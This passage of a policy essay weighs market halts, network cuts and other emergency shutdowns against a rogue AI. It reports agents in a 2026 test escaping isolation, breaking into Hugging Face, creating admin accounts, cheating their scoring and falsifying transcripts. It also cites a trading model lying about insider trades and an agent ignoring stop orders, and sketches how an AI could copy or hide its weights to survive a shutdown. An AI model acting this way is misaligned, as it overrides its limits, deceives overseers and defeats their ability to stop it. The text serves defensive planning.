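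A kill switch doesn't undo completed trades. If Knight had used one after 20 minutes, it would still have owned billions of dollars of shares it didn't want. Using a kill switch also requires somebody to have identified the firm to stop. An AI system trading through a few hundred stolen customer accounts at different brokers would look like a few hundred separate customers, and stopping it would raise the same problem as freezing its bank accounts.

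### Five seconds in May 2010

The best evidence that a very short halt can help comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Share prices had been falling all day because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 pm an investment fund's program began selling E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500. By 2:45 pm it had sold about 35,000 of them, and the remaining orders to buy E-minis had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

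At 2:45:28, software at CME, the Chicago exchange that runs the contract, paused trading in it for five seconds. CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) explains that the software does this when the next trades would set off a cascade of automatic sell orders. The price then rebounded. CME Group (2010) credits the five seconds with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, which brought buyers back.

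CME has an obvious interest in that account, and we can't know what would have happened without the pause. But prices had been falling steeply until the pause and began to recover within seconds of it, so it very probably helped. Five seconds is too short for a person to assess the news, but long enough for trading programs to detect prices that look low.

The fund's program kept selling until 2:51 pm, when the market was already rising, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The pause had interrupted its trades for five seconds but had not affected the program itself.

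The pause also covered only futures. About 14 per cent of shares and funds fell at least 10 per cent below their 2:40 pm price, and a few traded for one cent. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on. The CFTC and SEC recorded one view that this made matters worse by sending sellers to exchanges with fewer buyers, and another that it helped by giving buyers time to arrive. The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because its lowest threshold was then a 10 per cent fall, and the Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent. Regulators later lowered the threshold to 7 per cent and introduced Limit Up/Limit Down.

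### August 2015: halting the parts and not the whole

Limit Up/Limit Down worked poorly on the morning of 24 August 2015, when share prices fell sharply at the opening. The problems were mainly in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other, but to do this they need to know what the basket is worth.

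That morning, safeguards against a sell-off kept nearly half of the shares held by these funds from trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened. Traders had to guess what the funds were worth, and fund prices plunged. This set off 1,278 trading halts, 1,058 of them in just 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Each halt removed another price that traders could have used to value other assets.

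Late openings can't fully explain the volatility, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly even though every Nasdaq-listed share had opened on time. Still, halting some securities can make closely linked ones harder to price. If responders tried to contain a rogue AI by halting only the shares it was trading, they could make every fund that holds those shares harder to price.

### The four halts of March 2020

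The current market-wide circuit breaker first stopped trading in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. It halted the market four times in eight trading days, always at the 7 per cent threshold. The figures in this table come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which US exchanges prepared with advice from large trading firms.

| Date | S&P 500 reached −7% | Lowest point of the day | Close |
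|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On all four days the index fell further after trading resumed. A circuit breaker is meant to give buyers and sellers time to find each other when prices move too quickly, not to stop a decline. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts gave them that time without causing harm. Every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and the second-by-second swings in quoted prices soon settled to the level of other turbulent days that spring.

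That evidence is weaker than it sounds because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices usually swing most. Prices would have steadied somewhat even without the halts.

### The magnet effect

A halt could also speed up the fall it is meant to interrupt. If traders expect trading to stop once prices fall to a certain level, they have a reason to sell before then, and their selling pushes prices towards that level. Economists call this the magnet effect.

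The most famous example is the circuit breaker China introduced on 1 January 2016, which paused trading for 15 minutes when the country's main index fell 5 per cent and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. The index fell through both thresholds on 4 January, the first day of trading. On 7 January it fell 5 per cent within 15 minutes of the opening, then reached 7 per cent within a couple of minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the circuit breaker that night, after four trading days.

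The original US circuit breaker halted trading for the first time on 27 October 1997, after the market fell 4.5 per cent. Trading resumed half an hour later, but within 24 minutes the day's loss had reached about 7 per cent and the market closed for the day. The thresholds may have added to the selling because they were low and close together, and reaching the second ended trading for the day.

In 2016 an advisory subcommittee to the SEC cited China as a reason to raise the American threshold from 7 to 10 per cent. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group disagreed after the events of 2020, pointing out that the index had fallen 6.1 per cent on 11 March without reaching 7, and 12.2 per cent on 16 March without reaching 13. If the thresholds attracted prices, these near misses should have been less likely.

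Two near misses are too few to settle the question, but the thresholds' design could plausibly explain the difference. In China, after the first pause, a further fall of two percentage points would stop traders from selling until the next day. In the United States today, the second halt comes after a further six-point fall and lasts only 15 minutes, so traders have much less reason to panic.

Research on halts in general is also divided. The economists Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin compared halts in individual New York shares with periods when similar shares had moved just as much without a halt. In 1994 they reported that volatility on the first full day after a halt was 50 to 115 per cent higher than after the comparison periods. But exchanges often halt a share because important news is coming, and the news may have caused some of that volatility. In a theoretical model published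 in 2024 by Hui Chen and colleagues, a circuit breaker can raise volatility and make its own threshold more likely to be reached. By contrast, the World Federation of Exchanges, which represents the companies that run circuit breakers, presents the March 2020 halts as a success in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*.

A short pause with widely spaced thresholds seems to do little harm and probably some good. The evidence against halts is strongest for cases where traders fear they won't be able to exit their positions at all.

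### Closures lasting days or weeks

American stock exchanges did not open on 11 September 2001 and stayed closed until the following Monday, the longest closure since 1933. The attacks had damaged telephone and data lines in Lower Manhattan, and many trading firms had lost offices and staff. The closure delayed selling by four trading days but did not prevent it, and the Dow Jones index fell 7.1 per cent on the day the exchanges reopened.

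Moscow's exchange closed its share market on 28 February 2022, four days after the invasion of Ukraine, and began to reopen it on 24 March. Only 33 companies' shares traded at first, for about four hours. The authorities banned short selling (betting on a fall by selling borrowed shares), and foreign investors could not sell at all. Prices rose that day, but because so many likely sellers were barred from selling, the rise is weak evidence of what the shares were worth.

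Meanwhile, certificates representing shares in Sberbank and other Russian companies kept trading in London, where some lost more than 95 per cent of their value before the London Stock Exchange suspended them on 3 March. Closing one exchange had moved the selling to another with fewer buyers. A government that closed its markets to stop an AI system would need other countries to suspend trading in at least the largest companies within hours, because many of these trade on several continents.

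### The CME outage of November 2025

An accident at CME better shows how an unplanned closure affects investors. Its futures and options markets stopped on the evening of 27 November 2025, when the cooling system failed at a data centre near Chicago and temperatures inside rose above 38°C. That autumn, traders exchanged an average of more than 26 million contracts a day on these markets, covering shares, government bonds, currencies, oil and gold.

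CME had a backup site near New York but chose not to use it because it expected the fault to be brief. *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida et al., 2025) describes repeated emails telling customers that the problem would soon be over. The outage lasted more than ten hours. The data centre's owner first told its clients about cooling trouble at 4:19 that morning, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025), so there had been time to prepare the switch to the backup site.

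Investors could not change their positions during those hours. Many needed to replace expiring futures contracts with later ones before the month ended on the next trading day. A farmer or an airline using futures to insure against price changes would have had the same difficulty. Few could trade elsewhere, because CME has little competition in its main products. Some traded government bonds directly instead, but found fewer buyers and worse prices.

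Reopening took most of Friday. Stock futures were fully open by 8:30 am New York time, while bonds, metals and currencies came back gradually, as Finance News Network's *CME resumes trading after data-center cooling failure halts global futures markets* reports. Some market makers held back until they were sure the fault wouldn't return. After a halt aimed at a rogue AI, they would have more reason to hesitate, since nobody could promise that the AI had stopped trading.

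Trading opened normally on Sunday evening, and lasting damage seems to have been small, but the outage fell on Thanksgiving night, when American trading is at its quietest. During a ten-hour outage on a day like 16 March 2020, investors would have taken large losses without being able to sell or hedge.

### Why halts are so fast, and what they miss

A stock market can stop within seconds, whereas Egypt needed 20 minutes to withdraw most of its internet routes in 2011 and a stablecoin freeze can take nearly an hour. The market's software recalculates the S&P 500 every second and sends the halt message when the index crosses the threshold. Nobody has to find out why prices are falling or ask permission, because the exchanges and their regulator agreed on the rule in advance. Each exchange only has to stop its own computers from matching orders.

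Few trades therefore occur after a halt begins. During the four halts of March 2020, trading in all of the more than 9,000 listed shares and funds stopped promptly. CME still halted its stock futures by hand after hearing the news on a conference call, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the minute or so this took. Options exchanges carried out about 5,000 trades after the four halts had begun, then cancelled them. Network operators have no equivalent remedy, because they cannot take back a message after it has arrived.

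Circuit breakers act quickly because they respond to something simple to measure, such as a 7 per cent fall, but an AI system could do a great deal of harm without causing one. *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers told a model to maximise profits and obey securities law. The model traded on inside information and lied about doing so. Trades like these look ordinary and barely move the price, so they would not trigger a circuit breaker. Officials would have to find the trades and decide to order a halt, which would remove most of the speed advantage.

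A halt also stops trades on a particular venue but does not stop the program that places the orders. The fund's algorithm in 2010 kept selling after the pause, and Knight's software would have started again after a 15-minute halt. During a pause, an AI system could cancel its old orders, prepare new ones for the reopening auction or trade on a market that was still open.

### If AI makes crises faster

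Financial crises have usually taken days or weeks to develop. Danielsson and Uthemann argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024) that AI could shorten this to minutes or hours, even if every system does what its owner wants.

In one game-theory model, each bank or fund responds to a shock by either running, which means selling and calling in loans, or staying put. If the shock turns out to be minor, those that stay do better because they can buy cheaply from those that ran. If it becomes a crisis, the first to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt. Each firm's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the others to do. AI systems can work this out very quickly, and if they learn from the same data, they are likely to reach the same answer at the same time. This steadies the market if they all stay, but if they all run, the crisis arrives before the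 authorities have met to discuss it.

This argument is theoretical, and no AI-driven crisis has yet tested it. Danielsson also gives a reason to doubt that the systems would judge a crisis well, which is that crises are too rare to provide much data to learn from. This might make their behaviour worse, or less uniform than the model suggests.

Circuit breakers would face two difficulties in such a crisis. An AI system can learn the published thresholds and sell just before the market reaches them, an automated form of the magnet effect. Firms may also depend on AI so heavily that they can't switch it off. Danielsson warns that a shutdown could cause more disruption than it prevents, since many AI systems at different institutions interact. If the programs that a halt is meant to restrain also set prices and do most of the buying, a market that reopened without them would have few buyers.

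Danielsson instead proposes calming traders with a published threshold. A central bank would commit in advance to lend or buy automatically if prices fell by a set amount. A trading program that accounted for this commitment would have no reason to start a run, because it would gain nothing from a strategy that depends on prices falling further. A badly designed commitment would encourage firms to take more risk at the central bank's expense. The proposal also depends on the program trying to make money. An AI system trying to cause damage or raise cash quickly would sell anyway, and the central bank would be paying for the assets.

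### Trading at night and on weekends

The American circuit breaker works only during the main trading day. In *Market-wide circuit breakers*, the trading firm Optiver complains that no coordinated rules apply before the opening, when prices can already be moving fast. CME limits how far its stock futures can fall overnight, and they reached that limit before three of the four halts in March 2020. Investors could still sell the largest fund tracking the S&P 500, and the fund's price moved across a range of about 10 per cent before the market opened on 16 March.

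Exchanges have been planning to extend their trading hours. In October 2025, CME announced that it would offer cryptocurrency futures and options around the clock in 2026, and that December Nasdaq asked the SEC for permission to trade shares for 23 hours a day on weekdays. Unless the circuit breaker's hours are extended too, more trading will take place when no market-wide halt can stop it. The authorities will also have fewer quiet periods in which to announce a closure, such as the weekends over which governments have closed banks.

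Cryptocurrencies already trade around the clock, on hundreds of exchanges in many countries, without a shared circuit breaker. On Friday 10 October 2025, after American stock markets had closed, President Trump threatened China with new tariffs and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. Within a day, exchanges had automatically closed about $19 billion of customers' bets made with borrowed money. No authority could have paused all of those exchanges, and if some had stopped on their own, their customers would have moved to the others.

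Some companies now also sell digital tokens that track the price of American shares and can be traded on a blockchain at any time. If the New York exchanges halted, an AI system holding such tokens could keep selling them. It could not sell very many, because these markets are tiny compared with the exchanges and a large sale would quickly exhaust the buyers. For now, a halt in New York would still stop most trading by value, but it would be much less effective against an AI that needed only a few thousand dollars to rent another machine.

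## Which AI emergencies these measures could contain

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI reached the internet without permission and broke into another company, and OpenAI took more than eleven days to notice. Engineers at the two companies ended the incident with much smaller measures than a broad shutdown, and no government cut a network, froze a payment or halted a market. The incident is therefore a useful test of what a broad shutdown would have added.

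### How the July 2026 incident ended

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to isolate each agent from the internet and from the other agents. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the main dates:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reached the public internet |
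| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face and ran commands on 41 of its production machines |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC; responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion and took its first wider containment measures |
| By 23 July | Staff reported that they had shut down the main model's family and locked down its weights |
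| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model |
| 29 July | OpenAI shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family |

The attack slowed before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face's security team then cut network access, and the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face also revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines.

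A week later OpenAI took similar steps in its own systems. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by the agents and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used to exchange messages. OpenAI also blocked outbound traffic from the research environment and rebuilt the compromised systems.

Detecting the problem took about fifty times as long as starting to stop it. The alert came eleven and a half days after the agents first accessed the internet, and responders began ending the runs five and a half hours later. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security-monitoring tool.

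OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and using the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the ExploitGym agents, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

Finding out who was responsible caused a separate delay. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but could not name the model behind it. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI had written to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI learned its models were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it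 had found and was told that they had already been revoked.

### What a national shutdown would have added

A national network cut could have protected Hugging Face only between 11 and 13 July, when nobody yet knew that an AI company's agents were behind the attack. Cutting only international connections might not have separated the agents from their target, since both companies use servers in the United States. A complete domestic shutdown would have separated them, but Hugging Face achieved the same separation by disconnecting its own systems, without disrupting the rest of the country.

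The attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week by 20 July, when OpenAI knew enough to justify asking a government for help. The agents that set off the alert on 19 July were moving between machines inside OpenAI's environment. A national internet shutdown would have left those internal connections working.

A payment freeze would have done nothing either, since the agents ran on OpenAI's hardware and used leaked passwords, free public services and a machine that another company's customer was paying for.

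One incident in which the developer still controlled the hardware provides little evidence about emergencies in which it doesn't. Four cases cover most of the range of possible emergencies.

### A system in one known facility

If responders know which building the AI runs in, they can disconnect it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes this as relatively straightforward technically. The smallest case is an AI running on one person's computer. Fortune (2026) describes how Summer Yue, who works on agent safety at Meta, watched an agent delete emails in bulk and ignore repeated instructions to stop until she shut it down.

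In early 2026, AI companies could probably still have shut down a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start one. According to a later METR progress report (2026), those agents could not have made it survive a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected that to change within months, so the finding is weak reassurance now.

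A rogue AI could copy itself to computers elsewhere before anyone disconnects the building where it runs. Gruetzemacher uses the term "self-exfiltration window" for the period when a capable system has begun to operate independently but has not yet established itself anywhere else. Disconnecting it quickly is more useful during this window than at any later time.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. In that hour, a 10 Gbit/s line can carry 4.5 terabytes, enough for four copies of a one-terabyte model. To keep even one copy from leaving, the operator would have to limit outbound traffic to about 2.2 Gbit/s in advance. That might be too slow for a data centre that serves millions of customers, but it would probably be acceptable at a site used only for testing.

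Shutting down a whole country's network would cut the same connection out of the building, along with everyone else's. It makes sense only if responders suspect that a copy of the AI has already left, in which case they are no longer dealing with a single facility.

### Agents on rented or hacked machines

In this case the agents have spread to machines owned by cloud providers or victims, and responders can identify at least some of them. A broad internet cut would separate agents from victims on the other side of it and interrupt their orders. Agents with a model on the same machine would keep running, and any traffic the authorities allowed would continue. According to Hugging Face, the July agents directed their attack partly through ordinary public services. A whitelist like Iran's, which kept the software platform GitHub accessible, could leave such routes open.

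Narrower action is usually better here, because a provider can suspend one customer's machines and revoke their passwords. Some companies already sell tools for this. Scribner describes "Agent Kill Switch", from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft, which can stop a single request, one agent or a whole company's account by blocking the credentials agents need. The vendor says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That may be true of credentials the product manages, but some of the July agents could create new administrator credentials for themselves, so responders also need to isolate the machine.

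After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside companies during tests. According to Rep. Lieu's office, a vendor had given the models internet access by mistake. Closing that vendor's connection would have been enough to stop the break-ins.

The weak point of this approach is speed. The July agents went from one Hugging Face machine to administrator access on several groups of machines in less than 13 hours, over a weekend. If providers can't suspend accounts that quickly, a government could ask a cloud company to disconnect one region, or only the customers there who rent powerful GPUs. That would hurt many innocent customers, but far fewer than a national shutdown would.

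### Copies in many countries

The case for a broad cut is strongest when copies of the AI are running in places nobody has identified. Responders can suspend an account or unplug a building only if they know which one to target, but a network cut also affects machines they don't know about. It can slow the copying of weights between regions and prevent copies from working together.

The copies would keep running, though, and could still attack whatever they can reach on their side of the cut. RAND's analysis of a global shutdown found no quick way to disconnect every country, so copies abroad would keep some of their connections. Barnett and colleagues think that tracking down an AI spread across home computers could be very difficult or effectively impossible. A payment freeze would gradually remove copies on rented machines but not those on stolen ones.

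Internet providers could limit how fast homes can upload instead of cutting them off. At 1 Mbit/s, sending a 119-gigabyte model would take eleven days, while messages, card payments and most downloads would still work. This would help only early on, before many computers have the file. If a thousand home computers already had it, each could send a different thousandth, and a new machine could assemble a complete copy in about 16 minutes.

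### A system that essential services depend on

Suppose hospitals, power companies and delivery firms all rely on one AI system to plan their work, and it starts to behave dangerously. Cutting the network would stop their services along with the system. If part of the software runs on site, for example in a power station, it may keep running without a connection while the engineers who supervise it remotely lose contact. The AI could then have more control over the plant than before.

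*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off, yet find this increasingly difficult because it has no workable alternative. The paper adds that this is not inevitable, since independent fallback systems, staff who still know how to do the job, and rehearsed handovers can make switching off less disruptive. Responders could then remove the AI from one service at a time, starting where the harm is greatest. If these preparations had not been made, switching off the AI would cause nearly the same losses as switching off the network.

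A very short pause can still help, as the five-second halt in Chicago futures trading did in 2010, if the trouble comes from AI systems reacting to one another too quickly. It would not help a hospital whose staff no longer know how to work without the software.

| Emergency | What a broad network cut removes | What continues | What a payment freeze adds | What would probably work better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
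| One known facility | The AI's link to the outside, and everyone else's links | Activity inside the building | Almost nothing | Disconnecting the building; limiting its outbound traffic in advance |
| Rented or hacked machines | Links to victims and controllers across the cut | Agents with their own model; whitelisted services | Slow pressure on rented machines only | Suspending machines and revoking credentials together |
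| Copies in many countries | Much of the copying and coordination between regions | Every running copy; links within each region | Slow pressure on rented copies only | Nothing fully; provider suspensions and upload limits help early |
| Essential services | Remote AI, along with the services that use it | Software on site, possibly without supervision | More disruption, since the services need to pay suppliers | Moving one service at a time to a rehearsed fallback |

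### Gruetzemacher's framework

The table sorts emergencies by where the AI is. Gruetzemacher's framework, published in May 2026, also sorts them by whether the AI is working against the people trying to stop it.

In an adversarial loss of control, a system intentionally undermines human control. An accidental loss of control arises from the way systems interact or from society's dependence on them. For example, many trading or logistics agents might compete for the same resources faster than people can intervene, without any of them trying to escape.

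Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents. These are installed beforehand, act automatically, and are easy to reset, like a market halt or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. If a breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected. Adversarial cases call for escalating measures instead. Because the opponent adapts, officials authorise each step deliberately and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

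Both kinds of response come in three classes:

- Class 0 covers targeted measures, up to shutting down a single data centre.
- Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, for example by closing cloud regions or parts of the network.
- Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure on a large scale, including electricity, and accepts catastrophic harm in order to prevent something worse.

Responders choose a class based on how deeply the AI is embedded in infrastructure. They also consider how capable the AI is if it is adversarial, or how fast events are moving and how tightly the systems are connected if the incident is an accident. Gruetzemacher suggests using a class only when the damage from the incident approaches the damage the response itself would do. He thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm could be disastrous.

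The July incident was clearly Class 0. Gruetzemacher's example of that class, given two months earlier, was an agent that attacks other networks from a data centre until its operators terminate it and make future tests more secure. The incident may not even have been a loss of control in the strict sense, because OpenAI could stop the agents within hours of noticing them.

The incident is harder to classify as accidental or adversarial. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. Nobody had planned for them to cooperate, which fits the accidental category. But they tried to hide their cheating, and METR found that agents had falsified some part of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The falsifications were small, and OpenAI reports that none changed the logs its monitors read.

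A responder looking at the first alert could not have known any of this. Gruetzemacher accepts that the categories overlap, and he leaves detection and verification out of the framework, so it offers little help when someone has to choose. It seems safer to combine the two approaches. An automatic system could pause the agents at once, as if the problem were an accident, and staff could restart them only after the checks they would run if they faced an adversary. A mistake does little harm when the paused system is a test, and much more when it is a national network.

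### Why reconnecting can restart the problem

Before the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI had already shut down a compromised service and restarted too soon. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal service that supplied software packages. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. The tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service.

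The responders had fixed the flaws they knew about, but they then gave similar agents access to the same kind of service and the same test. Some of the test's tasks were probably impossible to solve honestly, so the agents had a strong reason to look for another flaw.

Similarly, on 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Removing a rogue AI therefore also means removing anything it left behind that another system could use.

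An AI that can copy itself could recover quickly from a national shutdown if even a few copies survived. Suppose it has 10,000 copies and responders use the shutdown to remove 99.9 per cent of them. If the remaining ten double in number every hour after the network returns, there will be 10,000 again in about ten hours.

Some surviving copies might stay hidden. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that splits its weights among many home devices before the shutdown and leaves behind a small program that reassembles the AI when the news suggests that the authorities are relaxing their measures. Running a model this way would be extremely slow, and the system would have had to break into a great many devices beforehand. Still, because of this possibility, a week without signs of the AI would not prove that the network was free of it.

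Even a complete inventory is hard to achieve. OpenAI owned the computers and had trained the models, yet it found another checkpoint six days after staff had reported the whole family shut down. A government would face a harder search because the machines would belong to millions of people.

Vermeer's paper for RAND proposes using specialised AI systems against a rogue AI. One type would hunt it down, and another, which he calls "digital vermin", would spread quickly and compete with it for computing resources. Gruetzemacher argues that both would be more useful for neutralising a rogue AI than for containing it, since neither would immediately cut off what it depends on. He adds that a hunter would probably need as much freedom as its target, leaving responders with a second powerful system to control. The hunter would also need a network to reach infected machines, so responders would have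 to reopen part of it before they knew it was safe.

They would do better to reopen in stages, reconnecting one region with rebuilt machines and new credentials and watching it for several days before adding the next. If a surviving copy doubled every hour, they would probably notice within a day, although a dormant one could stay undetected for longer. OpenAI took a similar approach after the July incident. It reviews each use of the affected models separately before allowing it again, and it did not automatically resume even its lower-risk security tests.

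### The case for a broad shutdown

Defenders can now do more with the time a shutdown gives them. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, and estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. If defenders can investigate that fast, a one-day shutdown may be long enough to find the machines that matter.

Cutting communications can also make a group of agents less capable. The July agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files to one another, and METR found that together they achieved things they could not have achieved alone. One agent gave the others hundreds of assignments. Closing their message board on the first evening would have left each agent to work alone. But the board was inside OpenAI's environment, so this is evidence for cutting the links between agents, wherever those links are. A national shutdown does that only for agents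 that rely on the links it cuts.

Gruetzemacher also argues that an AI considering seizing control has to plan for the possibility that people will shut down the infrastructure it needs. This threat is a credible deterrent only if society could survive the shutdown, so preparing hospitals and food supplies for one might discourage an AI from provoking it.

This argument applies only to a system that plans ahead and cares whether it survives. Some of the July agents gathered information for the group at the risk of failing their own tasks. A threat against individual copies might have little effect on such agents. It could also backfire, because a system that expects people to shut it down or replace it soon may decide to act while it still can. Gruetzemacher himself notes that a system in that position might take significant risks.

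### The case against

A capable AI system can prepare for a shutdown more easily than its opponents can. It can place complete copies of itself in several regions beforehand, give each copy the others' numerical addresses, and leave instructions for what to do when the connection disappears. None of these preparations depends on the network once the shutdown begins. Governments would have to discuss and rehearse their plans with thousands of companies, which would make the plans hard to hide from the system.

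A shutdown deprives defenders of the tools they use every day. OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out what had happened by comparing credentials and account names over ordinary communication channels. A shutdown at the time could have delayed them in establishing who was responsible.

When Hugging Face's investigators submitted real attack commands to externally hosted AI models for analysis, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware. In a network cut, every responder who depends on a hosted model would lose access to it, while a rogue AI with its own weights would keep its abilities.

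Which side has the better argument depends mostly on timing. A cut during the self-exfiltration window, before the AI has prepared anything, could stop it completely. The same cut two weeks later might hinder the defenders more than the AI. But evidence strong enough to justify disconnecting a country is likely to arrive late. In July, OpenAI needed twelve days from the agents' first internet access to establish what they had done, even with all the logs. Broad shutdowns therefore work best early, when officials have the least proof that one is needed. This is a good reason to invest in cuts small enough for officials to justify on suspicion alone.

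### Preparing narrow cuts in advance

Better monitoring would have saved the most time in July. OpenAI says its current system, which reads the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, though it makes this claim with hindsight. Scribner reports less encouraging results from Anthropic, which tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten tests and caught only eight every time.

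Because monitors miss things, companies also need to divide their networks in advance. OpenAI now puts high-risk agents behind two independent layers of network isolation and restricts outbound traffic to approved destinations. Machines inside the boundary are not supposed to be able to change it. This protection works even if nobody notices an attack, and it lets responders shut down one segment while leaving the rest running. OpenAI is also building a tool to stop every run of a particular test or type of agent at once, and a system that ends tests automatically if the staff on call don't respond.

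Dividing national infrastructure in the same way, with separate connections for essential services, would take much longer than dividing one company's network, because the national networks have many owners.

To disconnect the right building, responders also need to know where the powerful chips are. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues saw no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres, but judged that concentrating chips in a small number of registered data centres would take significant effort. In their assessment, neither chips that reliably report their own location nor methods for monitoring home computers existed yet, even as working prototypes.

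A register of data centres would be the best place to start. For each site, it should list the operator, the network connections and a telephone number that is answered day and night. The register would help in Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case, where a government has to find every company with a network connection into the data centre, but it would be useless against copies of an AI running on TV boxes.

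In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that run only with a valid licence. According to Scribner, versions of the technology exist, but engineers would have to harden them against sophisticated attacks, and the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build the technology into all such chips. A chip whose licence had expired would stop working even if it was offline, which no network cut can achieve. But if chips had to renew their licences over the internet, a long shutdown would also disable the chips that hospitals and investigators were using. Those users would need a way to renew offline that a rogue AI couldn't use.

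## Who could order a shutdown, and when it would be worth ordering

Even a well-prepared shutdown needs an order that carriers, banks and exchanges will obey. American laws give the president and financial regulators broad emergency powers over communications, payments and markets. Congress wrote these laws for wars, foreign enemies and financial panics, so officials might have to argue that a rogue AI resembles one of those before they could act.

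### American powers over networks

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to a power to shut down the internet. Its text, in govinfo's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, lets the president close radio stations, which today would include mobile masts, after proclaiming any national emergency. But the president can close a "facility or station for wire communication" only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States. Congress added the power over wires in January 1942, seven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

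These conditions make fixed lines harder for the president to close than other networks, yet fixed lines matter most against a rogue AI because data centres use them. A president might still try to close them, because the Act does not define "war" or "national emergency", as JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) points out. Courts usually defer to presidents on such questions, but no president has proclaimed that an American company's software amounts to a threat of war.

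Whether the power covers the internet is also untested. Jessica Rosenworcel, who served on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), acknowledged that nobody had directly applied section 706 to it, according to Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*. *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* recounts that a Senate committee nevertheless concluded in 2010 that the president could use section 706 to shut a network down. Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat* also counts internet networks among the wire facilities a president could close. That reading is probably right for cables and carriers' equipment, but it is much less clear whether a data centre full of GPUs is a facility for wire communication.

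Signing the order could take minutes. An order under Section 706 is reportedly among the emergency documents drafted in advance and locked in a White House safe, according to Brookings' *Donald Trump has threatened to shut down broadcasters but can he*, and the president doesn't have to warn Congress. Carrying it out across thousands of networks would take much longer, probably more than a day. Companies might also hesitate, because Section 706 protects carriers from liability when they give priority to essential traffic in wartime, but not when they close their networks. A carrier's lawyers would want to settle the question of liability before cutting off a hospital. The maximum fine for a company that disobeys is only $5,000 in most cases, although individuals can go to prison.

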